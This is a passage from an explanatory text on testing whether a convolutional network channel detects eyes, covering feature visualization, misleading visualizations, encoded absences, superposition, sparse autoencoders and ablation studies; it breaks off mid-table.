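Most of these designs transfer easily to a convolutional channel. An experimenter can show it the 31 combinations of parts, move an eye around inside an outline, or ask people to rate the images that excite it. Testing a network is simpler because it gives the same response to the same image every time, whereas Issa and DiCarlo had to show each combination ten times to average out the noise.

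*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that the response of face cells at first depends on the same features for faces and other objects, but that about 100 milliseconds after the picture appears, their response to faces begins to depend on different features. This change over time can't be tested in AlexNet, which processes an image in one pass and produces a single value for it at each position in a channel's map.

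Position also affects the cells and a convolutional channel differently. The cells in the posterior lateral patch responded to an eye in one part of the visual field, and moving a face far enough to one side could bring the other eye into that part. A convolutional channel's maximum activation can occur wherever the eye is in the image. The eye's position relative to the face outline can still affect that maximum, because the channel's filter has different weights for different places within its receptive field.

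The monkey results don't transfer to AlexNet either. Even within one monkey's brain, some patches depend more on single eyes and others on whole faces, and AlexNet learned from labelled photographs rather than from living with other monkeys. We therefore need to test conv5_151 directly to find out whether it responds to eyes or to faces. Testing the 31 combinations on 100 different faces would take 3,100 runs of the network, fewer than the 5,329 needed for a single occlusion map with Zhou and colleagues' settings.

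## Images computed to raise or lower the response

Edited photographs and drawings can test only the features that an experimenter thinks of. Someone who suspects that a channel detects eyes will draw eyes and dark discs, and may never try the pattern that activates the channel most. Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, uses a program to search for that pattern. The program makes many small changes to an image, each meant to raise the channel's response, and a person then tries to name what the finished image shows.

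Bardon and colleagues had to find images for monkeys' face cells by trial and error, because nobody can calculate how a living neuron's response depends on each pixel. This calculation is routine for a trained network.

### Following the gradient

The program starts with an image of random noise. It runs the image through the network, then works back through the layers to calculate the gradient, which contains one number for each colour value of each pixel. That number is the rate at which the channel score would rise if the colour value increased slightly. The program adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image and repeats the process with the new image. If x is the image, a(x) the channel score and η the step size, each step is

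x ← x + η ∂a/∂x.

The weights stay fixed and only the image changes, whereas training uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the search finds a local maximum. No small change can improve the final image, but a very different image might still score higher. For a channel that responds to both dog faces and flowers, one run might produce fur and another petals, so it is sensible to run the search several times from different noise images.

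The program should use the channel's value before the ReLU. If the starting noise leaves the channel at zero after the ReLU, small changes to the image usually don't change that value, so the gradient is zero and the search can't begin.

The computed image also depends on whether the program maximizes one position in the activation map or the whole map. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) mostly used the whole map in *Feature Visualization*. Every copy of a pattern the channel detects then adds to the response, so the image can fill up with copies. A computed image covered in eyes therefore doesn't show that the channel responds to groups of eyes.

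### What the regularizers do

Nothing in the update rule keeps the image similar to a photograph. For the filter with weights 1, 0, −1, the gradient is also 1, 0, −1, whatever the pixels are. With a step size of 1, each step brightens the left pixel by 1 and darkens the right one by 1, and this continues without limit.

In deep networks, the result is often an image of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the channel strongly. *Feature Visualization* attributes these partly to strides and pooling, and relates them to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Yosinski and colleagues therefore follow each step with a regularizer, an operation r that makes the image slightly more natural:

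x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x).

The table includes their regularizers and two other common kinds.

| Regularizer | What it does | What it suppresses | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 decay | Multiplies every value by slightly less than 1 | A few extreme pixels | Low contrast |
| Gaussian blur | Mixes each pixel with its neighbours | Fine patterns | Loss of real detail, such as eyelashes |
| Clipping | Sets pixels with small values or little effect to zero | Clutter | Loss of faint features |
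| Random transformation | Shifts, turns and resizes the image slightly before each step | Patterns that work only in one exact position | Loss of features that need exact alignment |
| Learned prior | Limits or steers the search with a model of real images | Unnatural images | Features that come from the model of real images |

L2 decay would keep the pixel values from growing without limit by shrinking them all after each step. If the program multiplies every value by 0.9, the left pixel settles at 9, because 0.9 × (9 + 1) = 9, and the right one settles at −9. Yosinski and colleagues' network subtracts the average ImageNet picture from its input, so zero stands for the average colour at each position, and the decay pulls each pixel toward that colour.

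In *Feature Visualization*, the program took 2,560 steps per image. Before each step, it shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. It adjusted the strengths of the broad and fine wave patterns that add up to the image, rather than the pixels directly. This reduced the fine noise, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert couldn't tell whether it only sped up the search or also changed which maximum the search found.

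### Animal faces or snouts?

*Feature Visualization* gives the main argument for computing images, which is that it "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations". For example, the photographs that excite channel 240 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4a show animal faces, but the caption comparing them with the computed image raises the possibility that the channel may detect snouts instead.

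A photograph of a snout usually also shows eyes, ears and fur, whether or not the channel responds to them. An image that starts as noise contains none of these, and the gradient adds them only if they raise the channel's response. If the computed image shows snouts without eyes and excites the channel strongly, eyes aren't necessary for a strong response. This is similar to a sufficiency test with a computed stimulus.

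The conclusion still depends on a person seeing a snout in what might just be a dark blob on a lighter one. A computed image can also contain a feature that the channel doesn't need. For channel 143 in the same layer, the first image showed two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then computed several images at once, with a diversity term in the score that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The researchers concluded that the channel responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

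Someone who had seen only the first image could easily have called this an eye channel. But the diversity term can also cause the opposite error, because pushing the images to differ can introduce unrelated features. *Feature Visualization* gives eyes as an example. It would be better to cover the eyes in the computed image and measure the score again than to name the channel after them.

Regularization can also make it unclear which parts of a computed image raise the channel's response. With little regularization, everything in the image is there because it raises the response, but much of it may never occur in photographs. A strong learned prior makes the image realistic, but a prior learned from photographs of animals may add eyes above a snout because the two usually occur together. As with a photograph, we then can't tell from the image alone whether the channel responds to the eyes,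 the snout or both.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches activations from real images instead of maximizing the response. For a channel inside the network, the program collects image patches that excite it, then adjusts a new image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those for the patches. This discourages repeated patterns, because real patches rarely contain many copies of a feature such as a snout.

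The patches also contain whatever accompanies the feature, such as grass behind an animal's face, so Görgün and colleagues weight each earlier activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the channel. Whether the image isolates the feature depends on that estimate. A realistic eye in a VITAL image is therefore a good reason to test whether the channel detects eyes, but the test is still necessary.

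### Can people predict a channel's response from these images?

If computed images show what causes a channel to respond, people who have seen them should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with channels from nine layers of InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

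For each channel, the researchers took an ImageNet photograph that strongly excited it and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel patch covering part of the picture. One copy had the patch where it lowered the channel's mean activation most, and the other had it where the activation stayed highest. Participants saw both copies and had to choose the one that excited the channel more. Most also saw nine reference images for the channel. Each of the five groups had 50 online participants, and the two first authors also took the test.

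| Reference images | Online participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Computed images | 67% or 68% (the paper gives both) |
| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and computed images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

Guessing would give 50%. Someone who knew the answer to a third of the questions and guessed the rest would score 67%, and someone who knew a fifth would score 60%. So the computed images helped only a little, and photographs helped just as much. The differences between the four kinds of reference images were not statistically significant.

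Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because the two first authors did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants. Simple rules that ignored the reference images also came close to the participants' scores. Choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave 63%, as did choosing the copy whose patch covered the less varied area. People without reference images may have reached 60% by using such rules.

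The experiment is good evidence against the claim that people can look at these images and know what drives a channel. Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs with strong responses and the two most extreme patch positions, which should have made the task fairly easy. However, accuracy varied considerably between channels, from high for a few to clearly below chance for one. People also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation.

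It is less clear what the result shows about the channels themselves. An image could accurately show a channel's preferred feature even if people can't recognize it, or a channel could respond to several features, only some of which appear in the images. The patches were also too large to test fine distinctions. InceptionV1's usual input is 224 pixels wide, so a 90-pixel patch covers 40% of the width and can easily hide both an animal's eyes and its snout. A person who wrongly believed that a snout channel detected eyes would often still choose the right copy.

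To test whether computed images help people tell eyes from snouts, the experimenter would need smaller patches that hide only the eyes in one copy and only the snout in the other. Even then, the evidence for what the channel responds to would be the measured activations, because people's answers would show only how well they had understood the channel.

### Networks with misleading visualizations

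Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found that a network can behave normally on photographs while the images computed for it show something unrelated. In one experiment, they altered InceptionV1 so that a new unit responded to feathers in photographs, but the image computed for that unit showed a doughnut.

They used an existing feather unit, F, and an existing doughnut unit, D. They also trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images from any stage of feature visualization, including the initial noise. With k larger than any activation of F or D, the rest of the circuit is

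B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C.

Suppose F is 40, D is 30 and k is 100. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 40 and A equals F. For a computed image, E is 0, so B is 30, C is 0 and A equals D. The search starts from noise, so it follows the gradient of the doughnut unit, D, from the first step, and the response to feathers never affects it.

Geirhos and colleagues built such a circuit for every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another of their methods needs no classifier. In a ResNet-50, they added filters that stay at zero for photographs but respond to the much higher activations that computed images produce. All 512 channels in one layer then had nearly the same computed image, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

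Both methods require someone to alter the network, which is unlikely for a standard copy of AlexNet. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They chose ten of its categories, computed images for the corresponding last-layer units and ran the images through the network. At each layer, they measured how similar the activations were to those for photographs of the same category. They scaled the results so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same category and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different categories.

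The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where a computed image of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of pizzas did. It rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images, and recommend using the visualizations to explore ideas rather than to confirm them.

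That conclusion seems a little too strong for a single channel in the middle of a network. The experiment tested units for whole categories, and an image can share the feature that excites a channel while differing from photographs in most other ways. A line drawing of a cat might also produce unusual activations in early layers. Geirhos and colleagues tested other unfamiliar images and found that they didn't give such low similarity, but those images were still photographs.

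The result does make computed images weaker evidence about why a channel responds to photographs. If a computed image excites a suspected eye channel through early channels that photographs of eyes hardly activate, it may not show why the suspected eye channel responds to photographs. The recommendation to treat computed images as a source of hypotheses is reasonable even without accepting the broader conclusion.

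### What the highest and lowest responses cannot determine

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what someone could learn from a perfect feature visualization. Suppose we know which images give a channel its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If we guess the midpoint for any other image, we will be wrong by at most half the range. They proved that no other way of guessing can guarantee a smaller error if all else we know is that the function computing the activation is a neural network. We can't even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest.

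Two imaginary channels show why. Let e be how clearly an eye is visible in a picture, from 0 to 1, and let s be the same for a snout. The first channel's activation is 9e + (1 − s), and the second's is e + 9(1 − s).

| Picture | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|
| Eye without a snout | 10 | 10 |
| Snout without an eye | 0 | 0 |
| Eye and snout | 9 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 9 |

Maximizing either channel gives an eye without a snout, and minimizing either gives a snout without an eye. But the first channel responds mostly to eyes, while the second responds mostly to the lack of a snout, so a photograph of a dog's whole face would activate the first but barely activate the second. Testing combinations of features, as in the bottom two rows, reveals this difference, which even perfect computed images would not show.

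The same limit applies to a list of the photographs that activate a channel most strongly. It does not apply to very simple functions, such as a linear function of one input, or to some functions whose output can change only slowly.

The theorems describe the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often channels in trained networks behave in misleading ways. There is weak evidence that simpler channels are easier to interpret. Across 84 InceptionV1 units, people scored higher on units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the search (the correlation between the change and people's scores was −0.36). A second measure of simplicity showed no such relationship.

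### Encoded absences

The second imaginary channel responds when something is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. A channel encodes the absence of a concept in a given picture if adding the concept lowers the channel's activation:

f(picture with the concept) < f(picture without the concept).

The definition refers to a particular picture because adding the same thing to another picture might have no effect. It also requires the concept to suppress the channel, so a channel for eyes doesn't encode the absence of trees just because it stays at zero for a photograph of a forest.

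A network can produce an encoded absence with one negative weight. Suppose one channel in the layer below responds to A and another to B. If a third channel has a weight of 1 from the first and −1 from the second, its value before the ReLU is

z = A − B.

The channel responds to "A and not B". It needs a positive contribution because otherwise its pre-activation z could never rise above zero, but that contribution can come from the bias instead of A. In that case, the channel is active by default, and B switches it off.

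Maximizing z gives an image with as much A and as little B as possible. A channel that responds to A and ignores B could have the same image, so the image gives no hint that B matters. To reveal B, the program has to go down the gradient instead:

x ← x − η ∂z/∂x.

Computing an image that minimizes a channel's response requires the value before the ReLU, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, among others, computed minimizing images before Hesse and colleagues, who added the interpretation that these images show what a channel encodes as absent.

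One of their tests used a small network that decided whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had learned a positive weight from a channel for red and blue pixels and a negative weight from a channel for green ones. The image patches that excited this output most showed only red and blue pixels, while those that excited it least showed the green pixel. The visible weights confirmed that the second result was correct.

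### Encoded absences in ImageNet networks

For larger networks, Hesse and colleagues searched photographs for the patches that activated each channel least, instead of computing images. They took the 100 photographs that activated a channel most, pasted a 48 by 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each and measured the channel's mean activation. The table gives the averages over the channels in the last convolutional layer.

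| Pasted patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches lowered the mean by a further 65% in VGG-19 and 81% in ResNet-50 compared with the random control patches. The effect was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 units in a vision transformer. It also occurred in earlier parts of ResNet-50 but was much weaker in the middle of the network.

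Almost every channel has some patch that lowers its activation, which is expected because most channels have negative weights and the researchers chose the lowest-scoring patches from a large collection. The size of the drop is more informative than the number of channels affected, but it has two possible explanations. The patch may suppress the response to the rest of the picture, or it may only add negative values to the mean. For example, if a map has 49 positions and a patch changes four of them from 0 to −20, the mean falls by about 1.6 even if the response to an eye elsewhere stays the same.

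Both cases fit the definition when the score is a mean, but only the first would make a channel miss an eye. The experimenter can tell them apart by placing the patch close enough to the eye to affect the activation at the eye's position, and recording that activation.

A label that contains "not" doesn't establish that the concept suppresses the channel either. An earlier method by Mu and Andreas labels channels with logical formulas, such as one concept and not another, based on where the channel is active. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the concepts this method had marked "not", the VGG-19 mean was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same channels.

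Hesse and colleagues examined the suppressing patches for a few ResNet-50 channels that were important for particular categories. One channel responded to Border Collies, and the patches that activated it least showed Leonbergers, another dog breed. This would help the network distinguish similar breeds. But for each channel, they had picked three similar patches by hand from the eight that activated it least, and the complete sets they published for two channels showed several different concepts.

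They also tested whether suppression affects the network's answers. For each photograph that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, they found the most important channel in the layer before the answer and pasted its eight least activating patches near the border. This changed the answer in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But much of the difference could come from the patches exciting channels for other categories. When the researchers allowed no channel in that layer to become more active, the figures were 8.2% and 3.5%. Suppression alone therefore seems to have a real but modest effect.

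### An eye channel that wheel spokes suppress

A wheel hub can look like an eye because both can be dark discs surrounded by a lighter area. A network could reduce this confusion by connecting a spoke channel to the eye channel with a negative weight. Suppose the eye channel's value before the ReLU is E − S, where E is the response of a lower channel that detects eye-like discs and S is the response of the spoke channel.

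| Photograph | E | S | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Eye seen through a bicycle wheel | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Wheel with an eye-like hub | 5 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| Spokes with the hub hidden | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| Clear sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An image computed to maximize this channel would show eyes or dark discs and no spokes. An experimenter who then tested hubs without spokes would get a response of 5 and might conclude that the channel detects dark discs. Photographs of complete wheels would give a response of 0, which would seem to support the eye label. The experimenter would need to know that spokes lower the response to interpret either result.

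The suppression also distorts the tests for eyes. Adding an eye to the spokes raises the value before the ReLU by 8, from −6 to 2, but raises the output by only 2, so recording only the output would underestimate the eye's effect by three quarters. On an occlusion map of the eye seen through a wheel, covering the spokes but not the eye would raise the response from 2 to 8, which the map would show as a negative fall. Such negative regions are worth investigating because they can reveal a suppressing feature without any computed images.

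If an image computed to minimize a suspected eye channel's response contains something like spokes, the next step is to add spokes beside the eye in a portrait that excites the channel. As a control, the experimenter can add the same lines in the same area, but parallel instead of meeting at a centre. If only the spokes lower the response at the eye's position, and they do so in many portraits, the channel encodes their absence. If both sets of lines lower it equally, the suppressing feature is probably something simpler, such as fine lines in general, and eyelashes or strands of hair might also suppress the channel.

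## Whether the channel is the right unit and whether the network uses it

Calling a channel the network's eye detector implies that the network represents eyes only in that channel and uses it to classify pictures. Recording the channel's response to altered pictures can't establish either claim, even if the channel passes every test with photographs, edits, drawings and computed images. The experimenter also has to compare the channel with combinations of channels and change the network itself.

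### Are channels easier to interpret than random mixtures?

At each position in conv5's activation maps, the layer produces 256 numbers, one per channel. A direction is a weighted combination of these numbers. If x is the list of activations and v the list of weights, the direction's response is

v · x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v₂₅₆x₂₅₆.

A single channel is the direction with a weight of 1 for that channel and 0 for all the others. An experimenter can collect the photographs that activate any direction most strongly and try to name it, as they would for a channel.

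In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the images that most activated random directions, which are randomly weighted mixtures of a layer's channels. In a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the images for a given direction shared features such as a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the photographs for a random direction also seemed to belong together, much like those for a single channel. They concluded that the meaning is in the layer as a whole rather than in its individual channels. If they were right, there would be no particular reason to study conv5_151 instead of a random mixture of all 256 channels.

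*Network Dissection* tested this idea by applying a random rotation to the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, which replaces the layer's 256 channels with 256 random mixtures of them. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer could undo it. The paper counted how many different concepts matched at least one channel or mixture with an overlap score above 0.04. The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the channels. With partial rotations, the number fell as the mixing increased.

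Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet. The number of matched concepts dropped in both. They also retrained the upper layers of a scene network, once on the ordinary output of the layers below and once on a rotated version. Accuracy was 51.9% with the ordinary output and 51.7% with the rotated version, so high accuracy is not evidence that a network's channels match concepts people can name.

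The conflict with Szegedy and colleagues' result seems to come mainly from using different measures. They judged each direction by the images that activated it most, while the overlap score is computed over a whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a random mixture of channels whose most activating images consistently showed heads, although its overlap score for heads was lower than that of the best single channel.

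As with single channels, the images that activate a direction most strongly can fail to show something else it responds to more weakly. Suppose a direction has a weight of 0.8 for a head channel and 0.6 for a wheel channel, and both channels have the same maximum activation. The top images for that direction may all show heads, even though wheels can activate it three quarters as strongly.

*Network Dissection* is therefore the better evidence and a good reason to prefer channels to random mixtures. But random mixtures are a weak comparison, because a carefully chosen mixture might still match eyes better than any channel does.

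### Features that share a channel

Polysemantic channels are a reason to look for such mixtures. Conv5_2, for example, responds to both dog faces and flowers. It may detect a single feature that people have no word for, such as a rounded shape with a dark centre. The cause may also be superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has channels by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

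Imagine a layer with only two channels that has to represent eyes, text and flowers. An eye gives activations of 10 and 0, text gives 0 and 10, and a flower gives 6 and 8. The next layer has three channels, which calculate

eye = max(0, c₁ − c₂)

text = max(0, c₂ − 1.5c₁)

flower = max(0, c₁ + c₂ − 10),

where c₁ and c₂ are the activations of the first two channels.

| Image patch | c₁ | c₂ | Eye | Text | Flower |
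|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Text | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Flower | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Eye and text | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The next layer correctly identifies an eye, text or a flower when only one of them is present. When an eye and text occur together, as on a poster of a face, it misses both and signals a flower. If that combination is rare, the error has little effect on the network's performance, and the network needs one fewer channel.

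Suppose an experimenter tests only the first channel. Eyes raise its activation to 10, removing them lowers it to 0, and text has no effect. Unless the test includes flowers, the channel will look like an eye detector. If it does, the experimenter will find that the channel is polysemantic, but could wrongly conclude that the layer confuses eyes with flowers, even though the difference c₁ − c₂ easily separates them.

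### Learning the directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes a layer's activations x, converts them into a longer list of feature activations f, and tries to reconstruct x from that list:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c.

Each column of D is a direction with a fixed length of 1, and f gives the amount of each direction in x. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the following sum small:

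‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes large feature activations, which encourages the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time. λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with two channels, an autoencoder with three features could learn the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could then describe a flower with one activation of 10 instead of activations of 6 and 8, which lowers the sum in the second term from 14 to 10.

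The same penalty can lead to a wrong description. For the poster, an eye of 10 and text of 10 add up to 20. A flower of 12.5 and an eye of 2.5 reconstruct the same activations and add up to only 15, so training would favour the flower.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found features that aren't apparent from single channels, including additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the known family. So even if the earlier conclusions about each curve channel are all correct, they give an incomplete list of the network's curve features.

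Some features may also be spread over channels in more than one layer, which is called cross-layer superposition. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples. Even the best direction within one layer would capture only part of such a feature. The paper also says that understanding InceptionV1 as a whole will take more work, and suggests automating the interpretation of features.

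A learned direction needs the same tests as a channel, with the direction's response in place of the channel's activation. Selection bias is a greater risk because an autoencoder can have thousands of features. The experimenter should therefore choose the direction with one set of photographs and test it with another.

The direction that best detects a feature can differ from the direction in which that feature changes the activations. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, describe a method that learns both. They build on a simple model of a layer's activations,

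x = αs + βd.

Here α is the strength of the concept, s is its encoding direction, and βd is everything unrelated to it. To recover α, we need a decoding direction w for which w · s = 1 and w · d = 0.

For example, suppose an eye raises only the first of two channels, so s = (1, 0), and high contrast raises both equally, so d = (1, 1). A low-contrast picture with an eye (α = 4, β = 1) gives activations of 5 and 1. A high-contrast picture without an eye (α = 0, β = 5) gives 5 and 5. The first channel's activation is the same for both pictures, but the decoding direction w = (1, −1) gives 4 for the first picture and 0 for the second.

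This could explain why a channel does well when an experimenter adds or removes eyes but badly on a labelled set of photographs. Contrast stays the same when only the eyes change, but it varies between photographs and causes false alarms. If the edits are clean, the average change they cause in all of a layer's channels estimates the encoding direction, which is a good reason to save activations for the whole layer and not just the suspected channel.

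Doumanoglou and colleagues report that their learned directions often scored substantially better on interpretability measures than directions from two older methods, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorization. Both older methods also produce mixtures of channels, so the comparison doesn't show whether learned directions are better than single channels.

### Switching off selective channels

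A channel can detect eyes reliably without affecting how the network classifies pictures. Ablation tests for this by setting the channel's output to zero for every picture and measuring how much worse the network classifies them. Unlike occlusion, ablation changes the network rather than the picture.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether selective channels matter more than others. They studied a small network without convolutions on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For each channel, they calculated class-conditional mean selectivity for the category with the highest average response, then measured how much the network's errors increased when they ablated that channel.

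In the convolutional networks, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. For CIFAR-10, selectivity and importance were negatively correlated (−0.428). Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues suggest that studying highly selective channels, or computing images that excite them, may therefore be misleading.

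This is a reasonable warning about channels for object categories, but it applies less clearly to eye channels. Morcos and colleagues point out that they didn't measure selectivity for features. In the imaginary dataset described earlier, where 400 of the 1,000 categories are animals, a channel that outputs 1 whenever an eye is visible and 0 otherwise would average 0.9 for any one animal category and about 0.42 for all the other categories together. Its selectivity would be

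(0.9 − 0.42) / (0.9 + 0.42) ≈ 0.36.

So a perfect eye detector would seem only moderately selective. If less selective channels matter to a network, eye channels could well be among them.

Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate. As they removed more channels, the five networks that were best at classifying new images lost less accuracy than the five worst. Networks that classify new images well may therefore depend less on any single channel, in which case removing even a useful one would often have little effect.

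The effect of removing a channel also depends on the value that replaces its output. In their CIFAR-10 networks, fixing channels at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. A researcher who reports that a channel is unimportant should therefore state which value they used.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy by category

A channel can be important for a few categories and barely affect overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single channels from an AlexNet that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing conv5 channel 115, which responds to beds, lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

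Each category has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 category drops. With an average of 0.2 points, the drops add up to about 73 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of these. The 23-point loss for youth hostels alone lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. An experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy could easily dismiss the channel as unimportant.

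For more than half of the conv5 channels, Zhou and colleagues found that removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points. The largest drop across 365 categories could be big partly by chance, so they also removed random directions from the layer. This generally caused smaller drops in the worst-affected category than removing channels did, which is further evidence that channels differ from random mixtures. This evidence doesn't depend on a list of concepts.

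Their results also help to reconcile the importance of selective channels with the findings of Morcos and colleagues. Removing a more selective channel tended to reduce overall accuracy less, but to reduce accuracy more on the category it affected most. Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict that category from a channel's overlap scores with labelled concepts. On two networks not used in training, the classifier was right for about 39% of the channels, far more than guessing among 365 categories would achieve.

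In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed groups of channels from the 512 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, also trained on 365 kinds of scene. The four channels whose individual removal most harmed the recognition of ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Channels removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Choosing among all 365 categories |
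|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | no figure |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 0.27% |

Bau and colleagues ranked the channels using training images and measured the effect of removing them on other images, so the selection of channels shouldn't have inflated these results. The pattern was similar for other categories. Removing the 20 most important channels for each category lowered the accuracy for that category to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

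The middle column gives equal weight to ski resorts and to all other scenes. It shows (H + 1 − F)/2, where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. If false alarms are close to zero, which is plausible with so many categories, a score of 81.4% means the network recognizes about 63% of ski resorts. Removing 20 channels lowers the score to 53.5%, which means the network recognizes only about 7% of them, yet overall accuracy falls by only 0.7 points.

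Ablation shows that the network uses these channels, but not what they detect. A channel that responds to any large white area would probably matter for recognizing ski resorts too, and removing it wouldn't reveal that "snow" was the wrong label. An experimenter still has to change the pictures to find out what the channel detects.

Superposition makes ablation harder to interpret. If we remove the first channel in the example with eyes, text and flowers, the next layer no longer detects eyes. It also classifies flowers as text, because a flower now gives activations of 0 and 8. But it now detects the text on the poster, which it missed before. Removing a channel labelled "eye" can therefore harm flower categories and improve the results for some other pictures. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports improvements of this kind in a VGG-19, where accuracy for some categories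 rose after removing 10% or 25% of the filters in a layer.

Bau and colleagues also examined adversarial examples, which are images altered to make the network misclassify them. When the network classified an altered image of a ski resort as a bedroom, the channels for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while those for beds, people's heads and sofas became more active where there were no such objects. Across 1,000 altered images, the channels that changed most were those that had mattered most for the original category and the wrong one. This supports the claim that the network uses these channels, but it also counts against reading their labels strictly, since a head detector shouldn't respond where there is no head.

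### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation removes a channel from a network that developed with that channel in place. It can also miss a channel's contribution if others carry the same information, much as covering one eye can have little effect while the other remains visible. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training instead. They added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

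loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A negative α discourages channels from responding mainly to one category, and a positive α encourages it. The selectivity measure was nearly the same as Morcos and colleagues' earlier one.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, an α of −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, and below 0.10 it got worse. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at an α of 5 accuracy was about 25%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level while losing only about 2% in accuracy.

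They also checked whether the selectivity had just moved from single channels to mixtures of channels, by searching each layer for the most selective mixtures. In general these also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the selectivity hadn't just moved. But in the last two convolutional layers the maximum selectivity of the mixtures hardly changed, which suggests that selective mixtures remained there even though the individual channels had become less selective.

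This is good evidence that a network can classify images well without channels that are highly selective for categories, but much weaker evidence about whether a network with ordinary training uses the selective channels it has. The ResNet-18 may have learned another way to classify the images because the penalty raised the training loss for the usual way. The penalty was also on selectivity for categories, so it may not have removed channels that detect parts many categories share, such as eyes.

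### Claims that an experiment could contradict

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that research on single channels relies too much on intuition and striking pictures. They recommend stating in advance what result would count against a claim, and they show how to turn a very weak hypothesis about feature-selective neurons into a strong one. The table adapts their four versions of the hypothesis to eyes.

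| Strength | Claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
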